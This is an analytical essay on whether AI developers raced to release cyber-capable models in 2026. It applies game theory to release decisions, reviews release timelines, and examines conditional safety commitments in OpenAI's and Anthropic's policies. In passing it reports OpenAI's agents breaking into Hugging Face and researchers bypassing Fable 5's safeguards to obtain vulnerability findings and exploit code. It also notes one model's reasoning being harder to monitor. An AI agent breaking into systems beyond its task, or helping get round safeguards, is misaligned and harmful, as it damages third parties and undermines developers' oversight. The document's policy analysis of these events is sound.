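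Other writers still apply the term "arms race" to states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI systems able to copy themselves could set off an intense security dilemma and arms race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives weight to Scharre's objections and adds that much depends on whether countries are reacting to each other or merely modernizing at the same time.

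### Do the developers fit the definition?

AI developers are rivals, but hardly adversaries in Gray's sense. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that profit drives them and that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success. A stronger Claude model threatens OpenAI's sales, whereas Britain feared that a stronger German fleet would lead to invasion. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, but that was a test gone wrong, not an attack on a competitor.

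ExploitBench scores rose rapidly between spring and September, but it is much less clear that rivalry caused the build-up. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, Anthropic would still want to sell a better programming assistant, and Anthropic says that attack skills come with better programming ability. In this respect the build-up looks more like the American naval expansion of the 1880s, which was not aimed at a particular rival, than the German expansion of 1900, which was aimed at Britain.

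Barry Buzan, another scholar of arms races, calls this kind of cause the "technological imperative". According to an excerpt in Perlego, it leads states to keep modernizing because technology keeps advancing, even without most of the other pressures to arm. Buzan reserves "arms racing" for the extreme cases, but he warns that rapid innovation blurs the boundary. Competition may well make developers train new models sooner, even if they would have trained them anyway.

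Competition over specialized security models is a better candidate for an arms race. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber for security work, and Google did the same with its Flash Cyber models, so not all of the resulting skill is a by-product. But both companies offer these models to defenders, and much of what they sell is help with fixing vulnerabilities. A fix, like the window bars in Jervis's example, protects its owner without threatening anyone else. The ability to write exploits, however, helps anyone who has the model, including attackers.

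In one respect, competing developers have less reason for restraint than states in an arms race. Two countries racing to build warships pay for the ships, and both suffer if the race ends in war. If a developer releases a model too early, the victims may be a hospital and its patients, and the developer suffers only if customers, courts or governments penalize it.

"Arms race", at least as biologists use the term, fits attackers and defenders better than it fits competing AI developers. Scharre describes how predators and prey repeatedly adapt to each other, often without either gaining a lasting advantage. For the developers, a more useful question is whether rivalry makes them release models sooner, or with weaker safeguards, than each would without rivals.

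### A model of racing developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how rivalry could affect safety in AI development. Several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

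A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers look for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that *n* teams have all chosen the same safety level *s*, and that none of them knows its own skill or any other team's. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ measures how widely skill varies. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The team also takes an additional risk ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s*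 = μ/(*en*), and if that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Safety therefore falls with more rivals or more enmity. It rises with μ, because lowering safety does less to improve a team's chance of winning when skill varies widely.

The table applies the researchers' formulas to teams with the maximum enmity of 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
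|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how skilled they and their rivals are makes teams more dangerous, because they can tell when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows its skill is low compensates by taking risks. When everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

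There are exceptions. If teams know only their own skill and μ is high, more rivals can make the race safer, because only low-skilled teams take risks and a low-skilled team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. When enmity and μ are both low, making every team's skill public can also be safer than having each team know only its own.

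In this model, published benchmark scores would be harmful, because developers can use them to see how close their rivals are. But several of the model's assumptions fit the competition in cybersecurity poorly. The race in the model has a single finish line, whereas GPT-5.5 completed the British AI Security Institute's simulated network attack soon after Mythos Preview did, and both companies went on selling models. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, but in practice a developer in fifth place can do harm by releasing an open-weight model with weak safeguards. A disaster is also equally bad for every team in the model, although a real company might lose little from an attack on somebody else's customers. Finally, the model leaves out customers who would pay more for a safer product.

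Its percentages are therefore not estimates of the actual risk. It seems likely, though, that the more general point also holds in cybersecurity: a developer with a small lead has more reason to hurry than one with a large lead.

### A game with two developers

A simpler game leaves out skill and covers only the decision to release. Two developers, A and B, each have a new model that is good at attack. Each can release its model now or hold it back to strengthen its safeguards. The numbers below are made up, and only their order matters at first. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

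| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by holding. So A does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it can arise even if neither side has bad intentions.

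Now suppose that a developer that releases alone gets only 2.5, perhaps because courts hold it liable for attacks or because customers stop trusting it. A then does better by holding if B holds, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5, but still does better by releasing if B releases. Both developers holding and both releasing are now stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Jervis analyzes the same pattern as the Stag Hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit.

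If A thinks B will hold with probability *p*, holding gives A an average of 1 + 2*p* and releasing gives 2 + 0.5*p*, so holding is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Even after the change, a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to hold or release will release.

Jervis lists several things that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the game:

- The gain from releasing alone could fall further. Besides liability and lost trust, large buyers could refuse models that outsiders have not tested.
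- Being the only one to hold could cost less. If this payoff rose from 1 to 1.75, A would need to think the chance of B holding only a little above one-third. A company with loyal customers or plenty of other income is already closer to this position, and can wait to see what its rival does.
- Holding together could pay more, for example if governments bought only from developers that had finished certain safety work.
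- Releasing together could pay less, for example if a wave of attacks led to strict laws for the whole industry.

Expectations can also change even if the payoffs do not. Jervis notes that a hunter who voices suspicion makes the others more likely to leave, which gives the first hunter more reason to leave too. A chief executive who says that competitors will release anyway could have the same effect. Written promises tied to rivals' behavior may help or hurt, depending on whether they lead others to expect restraint. This game depends on knowing what a rival intends to do, so knowledge can help here, although knowledge of a rival's skill usually does harm in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

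People can also overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer recommended building one after comparing what would happen if Britain did, if Russia did, and if both did. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would. A developer that asks only whether it or its rival should be first makes the same mistake.

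The game has only two developers, but a third could make it nearly pointless for them to hold back by releasing an open-weight model. The game also has them choose only once. Real developers face this choice repeatedly, so each can punish a rival's early release the next time, which makes cooperation easier. But Downs cautions in *Arms Race* that different patterns of incentives drove different arms races in history, and that no single strategy works for all of them. The game also counts only the developers' payoffs. Defenders can't use a model that both companies are holding back, so the best outcome for A and B may not be the best for a hospital with unpatched software.

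### Three explanations and what each predicts

In a *race to the bottom*, developers weaken their safeguards or shorten their testing because they fear losing customers to a less careful rival. The original payoffs in the two-developer game lead to this outcome.

Developers may instead be racing to protect customers. A company that sells to banks and software makers profits if those customers find and fix their security flaws before attackers find them, and it would be embarrassed if its own model helped the attackers. Some terms of Anthropic's Project Glasswing fit this account. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, partners could use Claude Mythos Preview on their own code before Anthropic or anyone else made a similar model widely available, and Anthropic gave $4 million to organizations that maintain open-source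 software.

The same article also suggests a less flattering explanation, that developers are in a marketing contest in which a model's perceived danger helps to sell it. In 2019, OpenAI promoted its language model GPT-2's ability to write plausible text but withheld the model, saying that people might use it for disinformation and spam. The public later embraced GPT-2's successors. The article sees "elements of a publicity stunt" in Anthropic's similar handling of Mythos Preview, but allows that the caution may be justified. Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model, which the public could not buy. Schneier calls Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and a reader of his blog found it suspicious that the publicity coincided with Anthropic's initial public offering.

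The comparison with GPT-2 shows that a developer can attract attention by withholding a model, but an announcement can be good publicity and still be true. Anthropic also had more evidence than a forecast of misuse, since OpenBSD's programmers confirmed and repaired the flaw that Mythos Preview found in their system. Developers' motives are hard to establish from outside, but their behavior is easier to check, and the three explanations predict different behavior.

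| | Timing | Access | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Developers release soon after a rival does, with less testing than they had planned | They admit more users whenever a rival does | They weaken them to match a less careful rival |
| Race to protect customers | They wait until the makers of important software have had time to repair it | They start with the people who maintain that software, including those who can't pay | They relax them for verified defenders and keep them for everyone else, whatever rivals do |
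| Marketing contest | They announce a model long before selling it, and sell it once it is ready or a rival catches up | They start with famous partners and likely big customers | They drop them when sales begin, without new evidence that it is safe to do so |

Some behavior fits more than one row. Apple and Microsoft make software that billions of people use, so a developer that wanted to protect the public would give them early access, and so would one that wanted famous names in its announcement. Anthropic's $100 million in credits could be a gift to defenders, a free trial for future customers, or quite possibly both. Giving access to volunteer maintainers is better evidence of a developer's motives, because they bring it little money or fame.

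A developer's behavior once a rival has an equally good model also reveals a lot about its motives. DeepLearning.AI points out that Anthropic had little to lose by withholding Mythos Preview while it outperformed the competition. After a rival catches up, every week of delay may cost sales, so a developer that still waits for repairs is risking revenue to be cautious. If it releases at once, with no new safeguards and the same flaws unrepaired, the customer-protection explanation becomes hard to believe, though a race to the bottom and a marketing contest both remain possible. The developer's testing records could help distinguish between those two, because only a race to the bottom predicts that it cut short planned work.

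## How developers released their security models in 2026

A developer with a strong security model has at least five ways to release it, listed here from the most closed to the most open:

- Internal use only: the developer's own staff run the model, and nobody else can.
- Named partners: the developer picks the organizations that get access.
- Verified tiers: defenders apply, and those who prove more about their identity and their work get a model that refuses less.
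- General release with safeguards: any customer can use the model, but it refuses dangerous requests or a filter blocks them.
- Open weights: anyone can download the model, as with GLM-5.3, and the developer cannot recall it.

A developer can release the same model in two ways. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for example, share one underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has few safeguards, to chosen partners and sold Fable 5, which has many, to the public.

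| Date in 2026 | Model | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | Named partners |
| April 14 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Verified tiers |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | General release with safeguards |
| June 9 | Claude Mythos 5 | Named partners |
| August | GLM-5.3 | Open weights, after two weeks with vetted partners |
| August 10 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Verified tiers |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | General release with safeguards, with the strongest security functions for a few testers |
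| October 6 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and other Claude models | Verified tiers |
| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected customers within a verified tier |

### April and May: chosen partners and verified defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on April 7 with eleven named launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco and JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic said it did this because similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. According to AFP's *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model*, the company wanted to give defenders a head start on repairs.

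Once the free credits ended, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not plan to sell the model to the public, but it hoped eventually to release models of the same class widely. It would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that restricting access to Mythos Preview sounded necessary to him.

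A week later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that is more permissive about cybersecurity work and can also analyze a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI limited it to the highest tiers of Trusted Access for Cyber, a verification program it planned to expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued against deciding centrally who may defend themselves and in favor of objective tests such as identity checks. It also warned that customers who don't let OpenAI keep records of their use might get less access.

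The two launches differed less than the companies' arguments for them. Like Anthropic, OpenAI first gave access to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber To Rival Anthropic's Mythos* (dpa-AFX, 2026) put the initial number at a few hundred users. That figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's roughly 50 partners, because one partner may employ thousands of engineers.

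The companies disagreed about whom to admit next. On April 29, OpenAI opened its program to vetted government bodies at every level, from federal agencies to local offices (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that cyber defense should not be reserved for the biggest companies. According to the same article, Anthropic believed a slower, more cautious approach was needed.

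OpenAI introduced Daybreak in May, according to The Hacker News (2026). GPT-5.5-Cyber came out around the same time, though *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) suggests June. Security researchers complained that the model still refused too often. In a later OpenAI test, it completed only 57.3% of requests for advanced security work.

### June: Fable 5 and the government order

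On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was inviting about 150 more organizations, from more than 15 countries, into Project Glasswing. They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have equally strong models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

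The same announcement said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public one week later.

The two statements can be partly reconciled. On June 2, Anthropic was discussing how to give the public Mythos-level security skills, which requires safeguards precise enough to separate attackers from defenders. Fable 5's classifiers did not attempt that distinction. They blocked clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as requests to find vulnerabilities, and many that were probably harmless. The public therefore got the model's other skills without most of its security skills.

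Still, Anthropic must have been preparing the launch when it made the June 2 announcement, which gave little hint that a public release was a week away. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before release, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

On June 12, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code that demonstrated an exploit.

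Anthropic disputes that this was dangerous. It says that the weaker models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic is defending its own product, but other researchers could check these results by repeating the test. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the US government's testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

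On June 26, the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier by then, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

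Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and faster warnings about ways to bypass their safeguards. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. A bypass's rating in the draft depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. By September, OpenAI was also working with industry partners on a common rating system. Competing developers can evidently cooperate on some safety standards, perhaps because one company's failure can bring government action against the others.

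### August and September: one OpenAI model released, another delayed

OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber on August 10 and divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer filters, for work such as investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work, including writing exploits. The company said it did this because defenders had less and less time to prepare before attackers used AI on a large scale.

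The tier mattered a great deal for the riskiest work. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2% for those with Blue access. Daybreak customers had to pass identity checks, accept monitoring and sign legal statements. From September, individual users also needed a physical security key to log in.

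OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber while it was still investigating its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) points out. OpenAI said the model had played no part in the break-in. It also said it had checked the model's dangerous abilities before launch and rated it "High", one level below "Critical". But it delayed publishing the model's *system card*, the developer's report on its safety tests, so outsiders could not examine the full results before customers began using the model.

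OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, its next general model. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It also held back a large training run for future versions until August 28. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", its first model to reach that level, and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards.

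OpenAI then gave different users different access to Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that a broad release was under way by September 10, without the most powerful security functions. A small group of testers got those first, and Daybreak Blue customers were to follow. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would at first interfere with legitimate work more than it wanted. The article also reports that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor under some conditions.

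Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

### October to December: tiers at both companies

On October 6, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its verification program for security professionals. The new program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the old verification program had covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. The merger therefore let many more defenders apply for a Mythos model.

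Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malicious software and confirming vulnerabilities. It is open to security teams, maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within days. Red Team Access adds authorized attacks on an organization's own systems or a client's. Individuals can't apply for it, and a review may take weeks. Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks. Anthropic reviews applicants for this tier together with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move into it.

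Anthropic also measured how much each tier allows by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 and the model completed four. With Red Team Access, they stopped none and the model completed 34.

By November, according to Shao, vetted defenders in Google's Fairwind program could also use Gemini 4 Argon, the company's strongest general model, without the usual security restrictions.

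OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber more narrowly on November 5, at first only to selected Daybreak Red customers. The rest of that tier was to follow over the next few weeks. OpenAI rated the model "Critical", and Help Net Security lists new safeguards against stolen passwords and against work outside a customer's authorization. OpenAI published a system card with its announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it had not done when it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also let more organizations and researchers test Astra through Daybreak Blue, two months after Astra's public release.

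Chinese developers became more cautious about open weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its newest Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot AI made their new models less capable of cyberattacks before releasing them. The Chinese government had proposed in October to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, so the companies may have been preparing for the ban. Alibaba may also have wanted to charge for a model that it would previously have released for free.

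By early December, OpenAI was planning another security model, GPT-6.2 Cyber. *OpenAI анонсировала GPT-6.2 Cyber и выделяет $25 млн на киберзащиту* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the model will be available through Amazon's cloud service, where approved customers can already use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI will also pay for up to $25 million in cloud credits, capped at $50,000 per customer, for organizations in sectors that provide essential services. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a new general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had by then taken over a well-protected simulated network in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

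### What the timing shows about a race

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber seven days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it had started preparing much earlier. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), OpenAI reported that its models' success rate on practice hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months. It expected further progress and was already planning for it.

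OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February. On April 9, two days after Anthropic's announcement, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI* relayed a report that OpenAI was working on a restricted security model. A week is probably too short to train a model, test it and build a verification program around it, so Anthropic's announcement is unlikely to have caused the project, though it could have changed when OpenAI launched the model or how it presented it.

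The two announcements could also have fallen close together by chance. Anthropic announced new access to its security models on April 7, June 2, June 9 and October 6. The weeks after those dates cover 28 of the 212 days from April 8 to November 5. OpenAI made five announcements in that period, on April 14, April 29, August 10, September 1 and November 5. If it had picked those dates at random, there would have been about a 50% chance of at least one falling within a week after an Anthropic announcement, and about a 15% chance of at least one falling in the week after Mythos Preview, the most important of Anthropic's announcements. The 15% figure makes a deliberate reply plausible, but a single case is weak evidence of a general habit. OpenAI's release calendar from March would show whether the company moved its April 14 announcement earlier.

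Developers widened access as rivals caught up. Anthropic had about 50 partners in April and about 200 in June, and it opened applications in October. By then, OpenAI's models had matched or passed Mythos Preview on several tests. OpenAI extended access from private security teams to local governments and then to allied governments. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and Ukraine's digital ministry among the users.

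Either a race between developers or a plan to protect customers would produce this pattern of widening access. A company that started with the most important software and then helped smaller organizations would also admit more users over time. Anthropic said in April, before OpenAI had announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, that it eventually wanted to release Mythos-class models widely. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether Anthropic widened access earlier than it had planned, which its internal schedules would show.

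Fable 5's pricing is better evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic had planned to drop the model from its subscriptions and charge for each use, but in July it decided to keep Fable 5 in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thinks competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps from a Kimi model, left Anthropic little choice, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. Willison is inferring this from outside the company, but his inference is convincing. Competition here gave more people affordable access to a model, and nothing suggests that Anthropic weakened the model's safeguards to provide it.

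Judging by the available figures, safeguards for the general public also became stronger, whereas a race to the bottom should have weakened them. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of forbidden requests and Astra refused 91.5%. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any of its earlier models. Both companies relaxed the rules for verified defenders, which is consistent with wanting to help customers repair their software. However, these are the developers' own measurements, and a verified tier protects the public only as long as the developer can keep attackers out of it.

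Astra's delay is harder to explain as part of a race. Fable 5 was already on sale, so OpenAI risked losing customers each week it held Astra back. The reported shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would be stronger evidence against a race, since OpenAI would have given up a launch altogether. But OpenAI had practical reasons for caution after the Hugging Face break-in. Another incident could have driven customers away or led to a government order like the one against Fable 5. As in the two-developer game, a developer facing such penalties may wait out of self-interest.

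While its investigation continued and parts of Astra's development were on hold, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber without a published system card. Only OpenAI's testing records would show whether it rushed the launch or had finished the tests but not written them up.

Government decisions make the timing even harder to interpret. The US government caused the Fable 5 suspension, decided when some organizations could use Mythos 5 again, and helps choose the members of Anthropic's most permissive tier. A pause or expansion that looks like a response to a competitor may have been a condition set by officials.

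### What holding back cost

Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5, and Anthropic gave up public sales of a Mythos model during that time. The $100 million in credits it promised partners probably cost it less than that, because the figure reflects the price customers pay, not the cost of running the model.

Anthropic may also have lost fewer sales by restricting Mythos Preview because its computing capacity was limited. Willison says that Anthropic originally planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions because it was concerned about having enough computers to run it. If capacity was already short in the spring, Anthropic could not have served everyone who wanted Mythos Preview anyway.

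The suspension of Fable 5 may have been more expensive, since paying customers lost a product. Anthropic did not choose to suspend it, but its earlier warnings about the Mythos models may have made the government quicker to act. The controls applied to Anthropic's newest models, although the company found that weaker models could also do what had alarmed the government. If warnings bring a company extra scrutiny while quieter rivals keep selling, developers have a reason to say less about what their models can do.

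OpenAI could delay Astra partly because it had released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July, and that model was strong enough to put pressure on Anthropic. Still, the security market was growing fast. Shao cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year's total. OpenAI had just hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. Neither OpenAI's September 1 announcement nor Anthropic's announcements about Mythos Preview and Fable 5 include an estimate of lost sales.

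Stricter safeguards also inconvenience customers for as long as they are in place. When Fable 5 blocks a programmer's harmless request, an older model answers instead, and an Astra user may have to restart an interrupted task. Some of these customers may switch to a developer that blocks less. The companies could measure this by comparing how many customers leave after a blocked request with how many leave otherwise. If the difference is large, their sales departments will have a strong argument for weaker safeguards.

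## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

Leading AI developers publish policies on how they will handle dangerous models. Commitments in these policies can be *unconditional*, such as "we will not release this model until our safeguards work". They can also be *conditional* on what other developers do, such as "we will wait if our rivals wait" or "we may relax our safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without any".

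In the two-developer game, a company that promises unconditionally to hold back gets the worst payoff if its rival releases. A conditional promise avoids that, and may persuade the rival to hold back too. But it gives the public less to rely on, because the least careful developer can free all the others from their promises.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could cause severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rates "High" for cybersecurity if, for example, it automates both finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. It rates "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development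 as well.

If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

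These conditions are weaker when the rival's model has open weights. Suppose OpenAI decided that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached the High level. Anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so OpenAI could be "more protective" with little more than an account check. Whether it could relax its own safeguards would then depend almost entirely on its own judgment about overall risk, and the framework gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase.

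The clause also allows OpenAI to change its safeguards for a whole "capability area", such as cybersecurity, not only for models at the rival's level. OpenAI could therefore cite a rival's High model as a reason to relax the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical. The condition about overall risk should prevent this if Astra can do much more harm than the rival's model.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not promise to announce when this has affected the outcome, so a rival's careless release could change a close decision without outsiders knowing.

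Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI can revise the framework at any time, and in April 2025 it expected to do so before any of its models reached the Critical level. When OpenAI gave Astra that rating in September 2026, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 update, although it described the safeguards that Critical models need.

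### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's older *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, and this commitment did not mention rivals. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, that the old policy specified which protections each level of capability required and committed the company to pause if it lacked them.

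Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this with promises that depend on what competitors do. The table summarizes those promises as they stand in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. The last row shows what the other three do not cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
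| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close, and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

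Anthropic could still pause without a lead. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and the current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. But rivals cannot plan around such a pause, because Anthropic has not committed to it.

The promises to delay have little to do with a model's cybersecurity capability. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. The policy's other thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems. None concerns cyberattacks, so Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits would not by itself have triggered a promise to delay, although Anthropic restricted the model anyway.

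The second row of the table is also hard to satisfy, because every relevant competitor has to be able to make a strong safety argument. If Anthropic has five such competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make one, the chance that all five can is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even if all five could, Anthropic would still need strong evidence of it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

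The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credits it for admitting this openly. The old promise was arguably never absolute, since Anthropic could always rewrite the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar promises. Still, a promise is harder to break when the company must first rewrite its policy in public. A conditional promise can lapse without that step as soon as a rival catches up.

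### The marginal-risk argument

Both companies' policies rely on what is often called the marginal-risk argument. *Marginal* here means additional: the harm that occurs with a release, minus the harm that would have occurred without it. The argument goes as follows:

1. Attackers can already get a rival's model.
2. That model is as useful to them as ours, costs them no more, and refuses no more of their requests.
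3. So attackers would gain little from getting ours too.
4. Releasing our model therefore adds little harm.

Anthropic argued this way in June, when it defended Claude Fable 5 by citing tests in which weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. This is the right kind of test, because it compares what attackers could get from each model on a particular task, but it doesn't show that the models are equally useful for other tasks.

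Two models with the same test score may still find different flaws. Suppose each finds 60% of the flaws in a program. The second model adds nothing if it finds the same ones as the first, but if their successes are independent, the two together find 84%, and attackers gain a lot from having both. The argument is stronger when models find more of the same flaws. The rediscovery that led Anthropic to shorten its disclosure deadlines suggests that this overlap is growing, but GPT-6 Cyber still found many flaws in Firefox that earlier models had missed.

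Costs can differ even when one model is free. An attacker who downloads a large open-weight model still has to buy or rent powerful computers, while a customer of a hosted model pays only for usage. A model that needs expert guidance is also more expensive to use than one a beginner can operate. If the new model halves the cost of each attack, an attacker with a fixed budget can make twice as many attempts.

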